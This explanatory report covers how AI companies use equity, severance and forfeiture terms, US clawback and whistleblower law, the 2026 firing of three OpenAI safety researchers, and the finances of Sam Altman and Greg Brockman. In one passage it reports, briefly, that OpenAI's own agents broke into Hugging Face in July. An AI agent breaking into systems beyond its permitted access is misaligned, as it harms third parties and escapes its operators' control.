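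In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The complaint alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. When a whistleblower's information leads to a large penalty, the SEC awards them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to disclose information to the authorities.

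The two alleged terms would have reinforced each other. For an employee deciding whether to report misconduct, a possible award helps offset the expected loss. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million award would cancel out a 5 percent chance of losing $2 million, because each is worth $100,000 in expectation. An employee who had waived the award would face the full expected loss.

The SEC investigates in private and does not have to announce when it drops a matter, so a complaint like this one can end without any public result. The allegation therefore remains weaker evidence than the exit papers, which anyone can read.

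### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in an online forum that some of the company's past severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped including them, that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them.

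How Anthropic's agreements compare with OpenAI's depends largely on what people received for signing. A severance agreement normally offers a leaver extra money, so someone who refuses is no worse off than if the company had offered nothing. If Anthropic's agreements followed this pattern, they bought silence with new money, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back equity people had already earned. A person who has to choose between a large payment and the freedom to speak is still under pressure, and the public is equally misled if it does not know about the deal.

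Anthropic's promise was narrower than OpenAI's in one respect: it covered only concerns about safety, while OpenAI freed former staff to criticise the company on any subject unless their non-disparagement clause was mutual. A former employee who wanted to say that Anthropic was badly managed would have had to judge whether that counted as a safety concern. Anthropic also made its admission about two months after the OpenAI papers became public, when former employees of AI companies were already discussing such agreements openly.

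### OpenAI's terms after the restructuring

OpenAI's 2024 promises were about PPUs, but its 2025 restructuring changed the form of staff equity. The promises protect holders of the newer shares only if the company wrote them into the new contracts or still considers itself bound by them. OpenAI has kept its control over transfers, and in 2025 it gave notice that unapproved sales are void.

OpenAI ended its vesting cliff in December 2025, so new employees lose less equity if they are dismissed early. The change did little for long-serving staff, who passed their cliffs years ago and have much more to lose.

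Tender offers have also made employees less dependent on the company. In the October 2025 sale, sellers received an average of about $11 million each, and several put remaining shares into charitable funds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. OpenAI can't block a sale that has already happened, so a researcher who has received $11 million can more easily afford to risk their remaining equity than a colleague who hasn't sold any shares.

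In August 2026, OpenAI completed another share sale, worth about $7 billion and open to current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. A Chinese-language report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), reports that preparations began after a $122 billion funding round in March.

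OpenAI has included former employees in share sales, which is the best public evidence that it has kept its 2024 promise on access to them. The company could still have excluded a particular critic, who might have had little way of proving why. When OpenAI buys the shares itself and also decides who may sell, it no longer needs an outside investor to agree on whose shares to buy.

Any remaining threat is also larger in dollar terms, because OpenAI is worth about ten times as much as in late 2023. A $1 million stake that had grown in line with the valuation since then would now be worth $9.9 million, although new share issues will have reduced the real figure. If a former employee thought losing the stake was as likely as before, the expected loss from speaking out would be about ten times as high. OpenAI's promises would have to reduce that perceived likelihood by about 90% to bring the expected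 loss back to its 2023 level.

A company can still take unvested equity from current employees by dismissing them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who disputed the company's reasons in an open letter and warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other staff (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, colleagues who believe the researchers will think they are more likely to lose their own unvested shares if they speak out, and no promise about vested equity protects those shares.

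## What the law lets a company take back, and whose speech it protects

A company can take back unvested shares more easily than equity or pay that a person has already earned. US law requires listed companies to recover some executive pay after an accounting error. Companies can also write their own penalties into contracts, within limits that differ sharply between Delaware and California. Whistleblower laws prohibit companies from punishing people for certain reports, but they protect very little of what people say in public.

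### When a listed company must recover pay

The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1* requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to have a written policy for recovering pay from executives, which is a clawback in the strict sense. They had to adopt their policies by December 2023. A company that does not adopt or follow one can lose its listing, according to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2023).

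The rule applies only when a company restates its accounts to correct a material failure to comply with financial reporting rules. Correcting a smaller error also counts if leaving it alone or fixing it in the current year's figures would make those figures materially wrong.

The rule covers current and former executive officers, but not ordinary researchers and engineers. Executive officers are the president, the heads of finance and accounting, vice-presidents in charge of a main part of the business, and anyone else who makes significant policy. When the SEC adopted the rule, it rejected requests to limit recovery to executives who were at fault for the error, because it thought Congress wanted executives to return money that belonged to shareholders even if they had done nothing wrong. A research chief who sets company policy would therefore have to repay excess pay even if they had never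 seen the accounts.

The company must recover only "incentive-based" pay, meaning pay that was granted, earned or vested at least partly because the company hit a financial target, which can be based on revenue, profit or share price. The policy covers pay from the three completed financial years before the date the company was required to restate its accounts. That date is when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, so directors cannot shield pay by delaying the decision.

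The rule exempts pay that someone received before becoming an executive officer or before the company listed. It therefore does not cover what executives at SpaceX and Anthropic received while those companies were private, and it does not apply to OpenAI at all.

### One restated year

Suppose the finance chief of a listed AI company received three kinds of pay in 2027. In May 2029, the board discovers that the company booked revenue from long contracts too early, and that its 2027 revenue was $9 billion, not $10 billion.

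| Pay in 2027 | Received | Due on corrected figures | Company must recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus of $500,000 for each $1 billion of revenue above $6 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 30,000 shares if the average share price reached $100, or 20,000 if it reached only $90 | 30,000 shares | 20,000 shares | 10,000 shares |
| 40,000 RSUs that vested with time | 40,000 shares | 40,000 shares | Nothing |

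The excess bonus is easy to calculate, but under the rule it must be repaid without any deduction for tax. If the finance chief paid 40 percent tax on the extra $500,000, they kept only $300,000 but still owe the company the full $500,000.

The second row requires an estimate, because nobody knows exactly what the share price would have been with correct accounts. The average price was $104, and the company estimates that the false revenue added $8 to it. At $96 a share, the finance chief would have received 20,000 shares. The company must document how it reached that estimate and give the documents to the exchange. It may abandon a recovery only in a few situations, such as when enforcing it would cost more than the amount to be recovered. It may not compensate the executive for the loss.

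The finance chief keeps all 40,000 RSUs because they vested over time, not based on results. If the finance chief sold the shares at $104, they also keep the $320,000 that the false revenue added to the proceeds. Most equity at AI companies vests over time.

During the SEC's consultation, several companies and advisers asked it to confirm that the rule did not cover time-vested awards. The pay consultancy Pay Governance warned that leaving them out could encourage boards to grant more of them. A board that did so would also weaken the link between pay and performance, a change investors tend to dislike.

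An older law, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, goes further in one respect by letting the SEC recover equity pay of any kind, along with profits from selling shares, for the 12 months after a company first publishes false accounts. But it applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and only if the company had to restate those accounts because of misconduct.

Neither law applies to a misleading statement that leaves the accounts correct. If a chief executive says in an interview that the next model will replace most accountants, sells $10 million of time-vested shares while the price is up, and turns out to be wrong, the company has nothing to restate. If the executive knew the claim was false, the SEC or investors could sue for fraud, but they would have to prove it. This is why the SEC is seeking repayment through the courts in the case of Nate, a shopping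 app whose founder allegedly lied about automation. In the earlier model of when an overstatement pays, mandatory clawback adds nothing to the expected cost of exaggerating what a product can do.

A company may choose a broader policy than the rule requires, and some policies cover misconduct or damage to the company's reputation. If the wording is broad enough, the company could also use the policy against a critic.

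Outsiders may soon find it harder to work out what executives at listed companies stand to gain. On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed that most companies disclose pay for two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). A company could then stop publishing the pay of a president or research chief who often speaks in public, unless investors pressed for it. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) sets out the proposal, which would change the disclosure rules but not the clawback rule. The proposal is not final, and the existing requirements still apply.

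### What clawbacks change

Many companies adopted clawbacks in the 2000s, long before they had to, and most of the research concerns these voluntary clawbacks. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2012), in *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting a clawback. Investors also reacted more strongly to their earnings, which suggests greater trust in the figures, and auditors charged them lower fees.

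The drop in restatements could mean that executives made fewer errors or that they admitted fewer, since those who would lose money in a restatement have a reason to do both. Auditors' lower fees suggest that executives weren't simply hiding more errors, because auditors see the books and would be unlikely to charge less if they thought so.

A company that voluntarily adopts a clawback may be improving its controls in other ways too. To account for this, DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) matched each adopter with a similar company that had no clawback and compared how the two changed. Adopters became less likely to exactly meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. A hidden difference between the companies, such as a new and stricter audit committee, could still explain the result.

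The least encouraging result comes from a second paper by Chan and the same co-authors, published in 2015. After adopting clawbacks, companies relied less on accruals to improve their earnings and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Total earnings management did not clearly fall. Cutting research never leads to a restatement, so it carries no risk of a clawback. Research spending also fell in the vesting studies when more of a CEO's equity was about to vest.

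Executives could plausibly make a similar switch from adjusting accounts to issuing confident forecasts, which cost less than cutting research and are no more likely to trigger a clawback. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured public statements. The mandatory rule will not make it much easier to test. Companies no longer choose whether to adopt clawbacks, which removes one source of bias, but few listed companies without them remain for comparison.

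### Forfeiture for competing in Delaware

Private companies have no duty to claw back pay, but they can put forfeiture terms in their contracts. Delaware's courts matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large US startups, are Delaware corporations. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court twice ruled that people can lose earned benefits for joining a competitor.

The first case, *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, involved six former partners of a financial services firm. Under the partnership agreement, the firm paid part of what it owed a departing partner over four years and could stop paying if the partner competed with it. The firm withheld sums ranging from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million. A lower court refused to enforce the term, treating it like a non-compete clause, which Delaware judges enforce only if it is reasonable in length and scope.

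The Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024. A non-compete clause lets an employer ask a judge to stop someone from working, which can leave them without a livelihood. The Cantor partners could work wherever they liked, but they gave up the money if they competed. The court treated this as a condition of payment that the partners had accepted, and held that judges should enforce such terms unless there was unconscionability, bad faith or some other extraordinary circumstance.

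That left open whether the ruling applied only to partnerships, whose members are often wealthy and well advised, and which have their own Delaware statute favouring freedom of contract. In December 2024, the court said in *LKQ v. Rutledge* that its reasoning in *Cantor* was not limited to partnerships. Robert Rutledge had been a plant manager at LKQ, a car parts company, and had received RSUs under agreements that penalised him for joining a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within days. LKQ wanted the proceeds of shares he had already received, so in this report's terms it was attempting a clawback as well as a forfeiture.

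Many AI researchers have more bargaining power than a plant manager, though few have more than a partner at a Wall Street firm. After *LKQ*, they would struggle to avoid a forfeiture term in Delaware by arguing that they were only employees.

### Would the same reasoning cover criticism?

Neither case involved criticism. Suppose Rana, the head of policy who resigned after 18 months with 18,000 RSUs, had agreed to lose them if she ever disparaged the company. At the listing price of $80, they would be worth $1.44 million.

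The company could argue that *Cantor* applies directly, because Rana can publish whatever she likes if she gives up the shares. Her case may even look weaker than the partners' did. Courts have long been suspicious of non-compete clauses because those clauses also harm customers and other employers, but they regularly enforce promises not to disparage.

Rana could reply that a company's loss is fairly predictable when a senior person joins a rival, whereas she could lose $1.44 million over one mild remark that did no measurable harm. A judge might find that unconscionable, or find bad faith if the company enforced the term against her but ignored worse remarks by people it liked. She could also argue that the public has an interest in hearing about dangerous technology. That argument might not get far, because Delaware's court gave little weight to the public's interest in competition once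 it had decided that nobody was restraining the partners.

Her best argument would depend on when she agreed to the term. The partners and Rutledge accepted their conditions when they received the benefit, but in 2024 OpenAI asked leavers for a new promise of silence in return for keeping units they had already earned. A new promise normally binds a person only if they receive something new in return, and keeping what they already own does not obviously count. OpenAI might have replied that its incorporation documents had always required leavers to sign a release, but a release of legal claims is much narrower than a lifelong promise not to criticise.

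Whichever side is right, few people in Rana's position would want to spend years in court finding out. An unclear law therefore makes losing the equity seem more likely, which strengthens the forfeiture threat.

### Why California is different

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff work in California, where the partners would probably have won. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court applied the section to a company that had stopped a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. The court treated the loss of money he had earned as a restraint, even though nobody had forbidden him to work.

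Section 16600 protects a person's ability to work, though, and criticizing a company is not usually part of that work, so Rana would have to rely on narrower laws. California employers may not forbid staff to discuss their working conditions. Since 2022, a separation agreement also may not stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, and the employer must give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. In 2024, OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days, which was close to this minimum. None of these laws clearly protects an opinion that a company is building AI too fast.

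She might also argue that vested equity is wages, which a California employer generally cannot take back once an employee has earned them. Courts have disagreed on whether equity counts as wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court accepted that restricted stock could count, but it let the company keep shares that had not vested when the employee resigned. Ten years earlier, a federal appeals court had held in *IBM v. Bajorek* that stock options were not wages.

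California law may protect executives less than it protects their staff. Since 2017, the state has barred employers from requiring people who live and work there to accept another state's law as a condition of employment. The ban does not apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated that part of the contract. Senior executives are the most likely to have had such a lawyer, so a company has a better chance of enforcing a Delaware law clause against them than against a junior engineer who signed a standard form.

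### Reports that a company may not punish

A company cannot lawfully use even a valid forfeiture term to punish someone for making certain reports. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. A company breaks the rule if it threatens to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a person, and the SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent.

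The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over separation agreements that let former staff report to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI alleged a similar waiver. In 2022 the SEC also acted against an individual, David Hansen, a co-founder of the startup NS8. An employee had raised concerns that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers, and Hansen helped cut off the employee's access to the company's computer systems. He paid a penalty of about $97,500 to settle.

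These sums are small compared with a grant worth millions of dollars. The rule is also limited by subject. It could cover a claim that a company lied to investors about its safety tests, but not a claim that the tests were too weak, unless the company had told investors otherwise. Executives have the same right as anyone else to contact the SEC, but they can find it harder to earn an award because officers and directors usually do not qualify for passing on what colleagues reported to them.

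The US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the SEC's whistleblower programme protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the SEC, not just to a manager. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, however, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor. Staff at SpaceX and Anthropic gained that protection in 2026.

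California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first of these laws to deal directly with AI safety. It covers developers of the models that require the most computing power. They may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

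SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a head of safety but probably not a finance chief. A chief executive could argue that managing such risks is part of the job, but nobody seems to have tested this in court.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend protection to all current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect them when they reported a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. Anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

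Congress had still not acted in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged it to strengthen the proposals before it. The paper argued that ordinary whistleblower law had failed people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity, because the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. A month later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that AI legislation had almost no chance of passing before the November elections.

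| Law | Who may receive the report | Are executives covered? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Yes | In force since 2011 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Government bodies, or people with authority inside the company | Yes, as employees | In force |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the company | Only if they handle critical safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
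| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal officials, Congress, or people with authority inside the company | Yes, as employees | Still a proposal in autumn 2026 |

No law in the table protects a newspaper interview, a podcast or an online post. But California forbids employers to control employees' political activities, which might cover an executive who campaigns for stricter regulation. Otherwise, an executive who criticises the company in public has to rely on their contract for protection.

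### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

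OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

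The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Each gave a different account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still working out its policies for an investigation without precedent.
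- Wang said the reason she had been given was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

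All three denied leaking information to the press about a less easily monitored design for OpenAI's models.

These accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to rebut if they are wrong, which counts in the researchers' favour. But the researchers are defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wanted to protect or risking a lawsuit. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is closer to the truth.

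Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, reserved judgement on the dismissals but said that California protects reports made to the government or inside the company, not those made to private outsiders or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that the three probably would not qualify as whistleblowers. SB 53 does not change that for anything they told METR, a private organisation. It could matter if OpenAI had punished them for warning its own executives, since all three seem to have had the kind of safety role the law covers. OpenAI denies doing so.

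No source reports what happened to the three researchers' equity, and their letter does not mention it. Under ordinary vesting terms, they would have stopped vesting on the day they left, as anyone dismissed for any reason would. There is no evidence that OpenAI cancelled vested shares or used equity to punish them. In the letter, the researchers warned that staff no longer knew what was allowed. That uncertainty could deter people with unvested shares even if every dismissal was justified.

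Earlier, in January 2026, OpenAI fired a more senior employee, a safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, because the company holds most of the evidence. They do not discuss her equity either.

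### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned in a post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin. He repeated his warning there.

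He described what happened to his equity in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four. He therefore lost the whole grant under the ordinary vesting rules, as he would have if he had left for a better-paid job, and Anthropic did not penalise him for speaking.

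Coxon answered the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a form of marketing by saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He was right as far as Anthropic's shares go, and he also had no vested shares there for the company to threaten. His first stock would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic listed, so leaving may have cost him a good deal of money, though he did not say how much.

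The sacrifice makes it more likely that he was sincere, although someone who leaves after four months gives up less than someone who leaves after four years. The sacrifice is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Coxon said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later. The law might not have protected such a report even if he had stayed, because it described neither a breach of the law nor a specific danger.

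Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his former employer. His warning was about the whole industry, so if it had lowered the value of AI companies, he would have lost money.

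## Sam Altman without shares and Greg Brockman with billions

Jacob Coxon argued that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had no shares in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar point since 2023, when he told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has a stake worth nearly $30 billion. Both men co-founded OpenAI and still help to run it, so comparing their public statements is a rough test of how much a shareholding matters. One weakness is that Altman has other ways to profit from OpenAI's decisions.

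### What Altman has said about his lack of equity

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied, according to AIChief. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer.

Three years later, Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged that answer at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Altman had not told the Senate about an interest in OpenAI held through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run. Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has since called it a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Even a hundredth of one percent of OpenAI would be worth about $85 million at a valuation of $852 billion.

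Altman's answer to the Senate was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, but incomplete if the senators wanted to know whether he would profit from OpenAI's growth. His investment in the fusion power company Helion was probably a more important omission than his Y Combinator interest. By then he had put $375 million into Helion and, by his own later testimony, had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with it. Kennedy had not asked about other investments, though.

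Altman also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outside money in young AI companies, until he gave up control in 2024. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, complained that he had not told the board he owned the fund.

In September 2024, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion and considering a change to a for-profit structure. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that it might give Altman 7 percent of the company, worth about $10 billion. Altman told a staff meeting that there was no plan for him to receive a "giant equity stake", according to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. He and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, also told staff that investors were concerned that he had no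 equity. The chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had discussed giving him equity, but not specific figures.

Altman still had no shares in February 2026, when *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) put his salary at $76,000. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reported that he called his lack of equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing" in a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026. He said that most people do not think about the world that way, and that he no longer wanted more "stuff" but wished he had just taken the stock.

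Altman's experience suggests that having no shares to promote does not necessarily make a chief executive more trusted, because listeners who cannot see an ordinary financial motive look for a hidden one. In his case, they could look for it in his outside investments. The remark could also help to justify a grant of shares before a listing, but that does not make it insincere.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

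At trial, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt with OpenAI* (2026) gives the value of each holding at the end of 2025. These are the main holdings, along with his Reddit stake, which he had sold by then.

| Company | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
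|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 on future energy supply |
| Stripe (payments software) | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Commercial deal |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | Over $600 million at its 2024 listing | Content partnership in May 2024 |

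Altman's stake in Helion matters most. The company has no revenue, and private investors have valued it at $5.4 billion. According to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026) in a letter to Altman, he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, which would have given OpenAI about 1.4 percent of the company. If Altman's stake had risen in line with the valuation, it would have gone from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. That paper gain of more than $9 billion would have been close to the value of the OpenAI grant that the press discussed in 2024. The real gain would have been smaller if OpenAI's new shares had carried better terms than his.

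Altman says he stayed out of decisions where he had a conflict of interest. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal. For the Reddit partnership, he said, other people were in the room with him and the board was to approve any final terms. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*.

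Recusal can keep a conflicted executive out of a negotiation, but his public statements can still influence the market. According to GeekWire, Altman acknowledged at the trial that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, work he used to do while chairing Helion's board. If he tells an audience that AI will need vastly more electricity, he may be describing OpenAI's needs accurately, but he is also making the case for companies such as Helion. The price incentive therefore applies to him through OpenAI's suppliers, even though he has no shares in OpenAI.

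### Brockman's stake and his diary

Brockman told the court on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had not invested any money of his own, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that stake is about 3.5 percent of the company. Each 1 percent change in OpenAI's value changes his wealth on paper by about $300 million.

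Brockman also has financial ties to Altman. In 2017, Altman gave him a share of the family office that manages Altman's wealth. The share was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). The head of Musk's family office warned in an email that Brockman might have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." He also owns shares in Helion, and he held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it.

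Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and used it to argue that he wanted to be rich. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing with Musk over the terms of a possible for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the line in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same entry, Brockman objected that Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*.

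OpenAI published longer extracts from the journal in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and accused Musk of quoting selectively. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk wanted a commitment on his own terms, including two more board seats, and that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused because they did not want to deceive him. The extracts partly support this. Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, which reads more like arguing with himself than carrying out a plan. But he conceded that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company.

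OpenAI's post does not discuss the line about $1 billion, but Brockman addressed it in court. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* (2026) reports that he testified that his financial interests have always come second to OpenAI's mission and that he received his stake when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Molo asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when Molo asked whether the fortune contradicted his "duty to humanity", Brockman said no and called OpenAI "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history".

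The diary is better evidence of Brockman's motives than his stake is, because he was writing for himself. It shows that money was one of his considerations in 2017, but not how heavily he weighed it, and it is weak evidence of why he made any particular public statement years later. Read literally, the entry weakens the idea that he promotes OpenAI for the money today, since he passed $1 billion long ago. But people's financial goals tend to grow with their wealth, so that reading may be too generous.

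### What the jury decided

Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He said they had got $38 million in donations from him by promising to build a nonprofit, then created a for-profit business to enrich themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages and both men removed from their posts. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI.

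On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk, who had sued in 2024, had missed the three-year legal deadline. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, as Fortune (2026) noted. It found that he had sued too late, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the accusation that Altman and Brockman acted for money. The jurors also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The trial did produce sworn testimony about Altman's and Brockman's finances, which is still useful evidence.

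### Regulation, risk and a listing

In 2023, Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) reports that two years later he warned them against rules that could slow the United States down in its race with China. He had no direct shares in OpenAI on either occasion, so a personal shareholding cannot explain the change. OpenAI's commercial interests, a new government in Washington, stronger Chinese competitors or a sincere change of mind could explain it.

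Altman often talks about danger. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he voiced fears that a few people could end up controlling AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) quotes his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. But in October, as the industry signed a voluntary safety pact with the Trump administration, he said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, according to a Fortune headline's paraphrase.

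Brockman's best-known statements are about progress. "There's no bend in the scaling laws," he told Fortune (2025), meaning that larger models trained on more data continue to improve predictably. In September 2026, he was the public face of OpenAI's Astra model launch. An optimistic forecast from him could raise the value of his stake, but his job also gives him a reason to make one. He is in charge of OpenAI's data centres and has to persuade suppliers and investors that more computing power is worth paying for.

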